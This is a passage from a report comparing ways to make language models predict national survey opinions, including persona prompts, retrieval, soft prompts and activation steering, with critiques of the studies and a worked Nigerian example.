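Asking for a prediction reduced the distance from the human answers by between 6 and 21 percent. Some of the remaining distance is unavoidable because each model gave a single answer to questions on which people disagree. Wedgwood and colleagues compare the models by how much they improved, which puts Claude at a slight disadvantage because it started closer to the human answers. It improved only a quarter as much as Gemini, but the two ended up 0.002 apart. Gemini also left a fifth of the questions unanswered, often in Arabic, and the average excludes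 those.

The prompts helped most for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India, China and Kenya. For GPT-5.4, asking for a prediction reduced the distance by only 0.025 for the United States and 0.010 for Great Britain, and Qwen got worse for both. Religion and science were the easiest topics, and trust in institutions was the hardest. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions and missed the high trust that Chinese respondents reported.

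Wedgwood and colleagues also tried three smaller models built for particular languages. In Arabic, Jais-2-8B moved slightly away from the human answers when asked to predict them (−0.022), while GPT-5.4 moved toward them by 0.114. In Russian, YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B improved by 0.010 and GPT-5.4 by 0.081. In Hindi, Airavata improved by 0.031 and GPT-5.4 by 0.093. These are again changes from each model's own starting point, so they don't show which model ended up closest to the human answers. None of the three smaller models was trained on survey answers either. Still, the results suggest that a local model won't necessarily be good at predicting local opinion.

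### Putting real answers in the prompt

A model can pick up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt without changing its weights. In *Self-Alignment*, Choenni and Shutova used this to give models information about a country. They turned survey questions into 237 fill-in-the-blank statements, such as "Religion is ___ to me", each with two possible answers. Before each test statement, they placed five others, each completed with the target country's majority answer.

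For 117 of the statements, Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, failed at least once in ten tries to give the American majority's answer. With the five examples, it gave that answer more often for 73 percent of these statements. The examples worked best when they shared words with the test statement, and their order made no difference.

The 73 percent is less impressive than it sounds because it leaves out the other 120 statements, on which the examples could only have made the model's answers worse. Some of the 117 might also have improved on a second try without any examples, since the model's answers vary. The method also aims only at the majority answer, so even a perfect result would erase all disagreement.

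*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* puts survey data into the prompt in another way. The team took real respondents' answers to the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map and had a language model turn each answer into a sentence beginning with "You". The sentences were hedged so that one about opposing homosexuality, for instance, wouldn't suggest that the person is conservative about everything. Predictions got worse without these hedges. Twelve models then answered 35 other survey questions as these people, and the team averaged their answers for each of ten countries and territories.

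The table gives the gap between the models' average answer and the human average, as a share of the answer scale.

| Prompt | Average of 12 models | GPT-5.4 | Gemma 4 E4B | GPT-5.4, Ghana only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer as a typical human | 0.164 | 0.154 | 0.164 | 0.195 |
| Country | 0.154 | 0.144 | 0.166 | 0.146 |
| Demographic persona | 0.138 | 0.116 | 0.150 | 0.153 |
| Value persona | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.117 | 0.097 |

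Gemma 4 E4B, the smallest of the twelve models, had an error of 0.117 when prompted with value personas, lower than GPT-5.4's 0.144 when given only a country name. Neither model was trained on survey data. A weak model given survey data in its prompt can evidently beat a much stronger one that lacks it.

Some of the test questions resemble the questions the personas are based on. The personas describe how important God is to someone, how happy they are and whether they would sign a petition, and the test questions cover the importance of religion, satisfaction with life and joining boycotts. The method would probably help less with subjects the personas don't cover.

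Retrieval chooses the survey data separately for each person. *ValuesRAG* (Seo, Yuan and Bu, 2025) uses a language model to summarize each World Values Survey respondent's values and background. To predict someone's answers in a different survey, it finds the 100 respondents with the most similar backgrounds, reranks them with a second model, and puts the value summaries of the top three in the prompt.

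With GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, retrieval averaged 62.0 percent accuracy across six regional surveys, compared with 57.6 percent for a prompt that described only the person's background and 51.2 percent for five example answers. On Afrobarometer, which covers 34 African countries, retrieval scored 59.5 percent and the background prompt scored 55.6. Retrieving a single summary gave most of the benefit, averaging 60.8 percent across the six surveys, and retrieving ten did no better.

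Seo and colleagues reduced every answer to one of two sides, such as agree or disagree, and these scores are low for a two-way choice. Always picking the more popular side would be right at least half the time on every question, and 70 percent of the time on a question that splits 70 to 30. Seo and colleagues did not include this baseline, so retrieval may not beat it. They also chose the five examples at random, which Choenni and Shutova had found to work less well than choosing similar questions.

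### Soft prompts and steering

A language model converts the words of a prompt into vectors. A soft prompt is a short series of vectors that needn't correspond to any words. An algorithm adjusts these vectors until the model behaves as desired. In *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning*, Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues (2025) used ten such vectors per country and left the model's weights unchanged.

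Their target was each country's set of scores on Hofstede's questionnaire. The score for individualism, for example, is

35 × (Q4 − Q1) + 35 × (Q9 − Q6) + C

where each Q is the average answer to a question and C is a constant. Such scores exist only once the model has answered the questions, so there is no correct answer to train on for any single one. Masoud and colleagues therefore used a trial-and-error method called differential evolution. It starts with seven candidate prompts, has the model complete the questionnaire with each, and mixes the candidates to make new ones. A new candidate replaces an old one if its scores are closer to the country's, and the process repeats up to 50 times.

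Masoud and colleagues tested four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on Saudi Arabia, the United States, China and India. Soft prompts brought the Hofstede scores closer than a persona prompt did in 15 of the 16 combinations, but the baselines were weak. The formula for each dimension adds differences between pairs of answers to a constant, so a model that gives the same answer throughout scores the constant on every dimension, and its error depends only on the country. With two example sentences in the prompt, three models had an error of exactly 26.24 for China. They had probably given the same answer to every question, or answers that the program couldn't read, which were recorded as the middle option. The soft prompts may have done better partly because they got the models to answer the questions at all.

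The World Values Survey is a better test because the soft prompts were not trained on it. On that survey, the two example sentences gave a lower error than the soft prompt in 9 of the 16 combinations. These sentences were generic remarks by GPT-4, such as that Saudi Arabians value hospitality, and contained no survey answers. Soft prompts are also hard to recommend as a way to save computing time over fine-tuning. Each one took an average of 24 hours to train on a powerful graphics processor, while Czolgowski and Iyasele trained their adapter for Bielik in less than 15 minutes.

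Activation steering intervenes later, while the model is processing the text. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, wrote dilemmas based on the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. In one, a company is considering replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model has to support or oppose the change. They recorded the model's hidden states for the two options in each training dilemma and averaged the differences between them. The result is a vector v that points from, say, traditional to secular values. During use, a program adds it to the hidden state h in four of the model's layers:

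h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength and, if negative, reverses the direction. The table shows how far three small models were from India's position on the map. The detailed persona describes a person who gives the country's average answer to each of the ten questions.

| Model | No country in the prompt | Detailed persona | Persona and steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.45 | 2.20 | 1.86 |
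| Qwen3 4B | 3.59 | 2.40 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.66 | 2.55 | 0.75 |

Steering moved two of the models a long way toward the target country's position on the map, but the researchers had built that position into the method in two ways. The persona contains the country's answers to the same ten questions that determine its position, and the researchers chose α to bring the model as close as possible to it. They tested the models with new dilemmas on the same ten subjects, so the result is little evidence about other opinions. They also seem to have read the answer scale for happiness backwards, because all four personas, including the Danish one, describe someone who is "not very happy" or "not at all happy".

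Steering is also imprecise. Without a persona, moving a model one unit along one axis of the map also moved it 0.72 to 0.81 units along the other. Dang and colleagues point out that the two axes are correlated among real countries, so some of this may be realistic, but it is a problem for a team that wants to change only one. Both the persona prompt and steering also lowered Gemma's score on a general knowledge test, from 60.8 percent to 56.2 with the persona alone and to 53.6 with both.

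### Has a small trained model beaten a strong prompted one?

Trained models have done better than GPT-4o in two studies. Ziaei's survey-trained Tulu 3 70B was right 57.9 percent of the time, compared with 52.8 percent for GPT-4o, and Kolluri and colleagues found that a trained Qwen2.5 14B predicted the results of experiments better than GPT-4o did. In *CUMA*, Sun and colleagues found that training also adds to what a persona prompt achieves on the same model. But most of the training methods that Yao and colleagues compared did no better than a one-line role-play prompt.

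The comparisons with GPT-4o were uneven. Ziaei gave all the chat models the same prompt, but Tulu had also been trained on survey answers drawn from a pool of 100,000, and GPT-4o was given none of them. Kolluri and colleagues did give GPT-4o five examples, which closed more than half of the gap created by training on millions of responses.

The value personas make it more likely that access to data explains much of the difference. A fair comparison would give both models the same survey answers, one through training and the other through its prompt, and test them on the same new questions. Nobody seems to have run one. Training could still do better, because a prompt holds far fewer answers than a training set, and a model might learn patterns from 100,000 answers that don't appear in a handful of examples.

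There is no evidence on the strongest models of late 2026. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 and others on European survey questions, but no published study appears to compare even these models with a survey-trained one. A better general model might make training unnecessary, or it might still fail on trust in institutions, where GPT-5.4 did badly.

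### Predicting Nigerian answers to a new question

Suppose a team wants to know whether Nigerians would trust a government app with their medical records. No survey has included this question, which is answered on a scale from 1 to 4.

The cheapest first step is to ask a strong model how someone from Nigeria would answer, wording the question several ways and listing the options in both orders. GPT-5.4 did fairly well for Kenya, the only sub-Saharan country in the study by Wedgwood and colleagues, but that result may not carry over to this question, which is about trust in an institution.

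Nigeria took part in Wave 7 of the World Values Survey, so the team can also build value personas from real Nigerian respondents. In Ghana, the nearest case with published results, value personas cut GPT-5.4's error from 0.146 to 0.097. The team should first test the personas on existing Nigerian questions about trust and compare the predictions with a simple guess, such as the average answer in neighboring countries.

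An error of 0.097 is still large. In this report's four-point example, the standard deviation is a third of the scale, so the average of n randomly chosen people would miss the true average by about 0.8 × 0.33 / √n of the scale. By this rough calculation, GPT-5.4 with value personas is about as accurate as averaging the answers of eight random Ghanaians, and with a country prompt it is about as accurate as averaging three.

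Training a model for this one question is hard to justify. When Cao and colleagues tested the base version of Llama 3 8B on new questions in African countries, training raised its score only from 0.759 to 0.773. Ziaei's trained Tulu kept just 11 percent of the spread in Nigerian answers. Training is easier to justify if the team has hundreds of questions to predict, can't send them to an outside company, or needs full answer distributions. It should then train on those distributions, as Suh and colleagues did.

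If a decision depends on the answer, the team should interview Nigerians. The model can still help a little, by a method that Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tested on American data. It needs a small survey and a much larger file that lists people's age, region, education and so on but not their opinions. The estimate is

average prediction in the large file + average of (real answer − prediction) in the survey

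Suppose the model predicts that 70 percent of the people in the large file would trust the app. Among 500 people interviewed, it predicted 69 percent, but only 58 percent said they would. The prediction was 11 points too high, so subtracting 11 from 70 gives an estimate of 59 percent. This correction removes the model's overall bias, however large. The model makes the estimate more precise, because the interviews have to measure only the part of people's opinions that it failed to predict.

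If the predictions explain a share R² of the variation in people's answers, n interviews count as about n / (1 − R²). With an R² of 0.10, the 500 interviews would count as 556. Wei and Zhu found gains of about 7 to 12 percent for conventional statistical models trained on survey data, and smaller gains for language models. Their large dataset came from the American Community Survey, and a team in Nigeria may struggle to find anything comparable.
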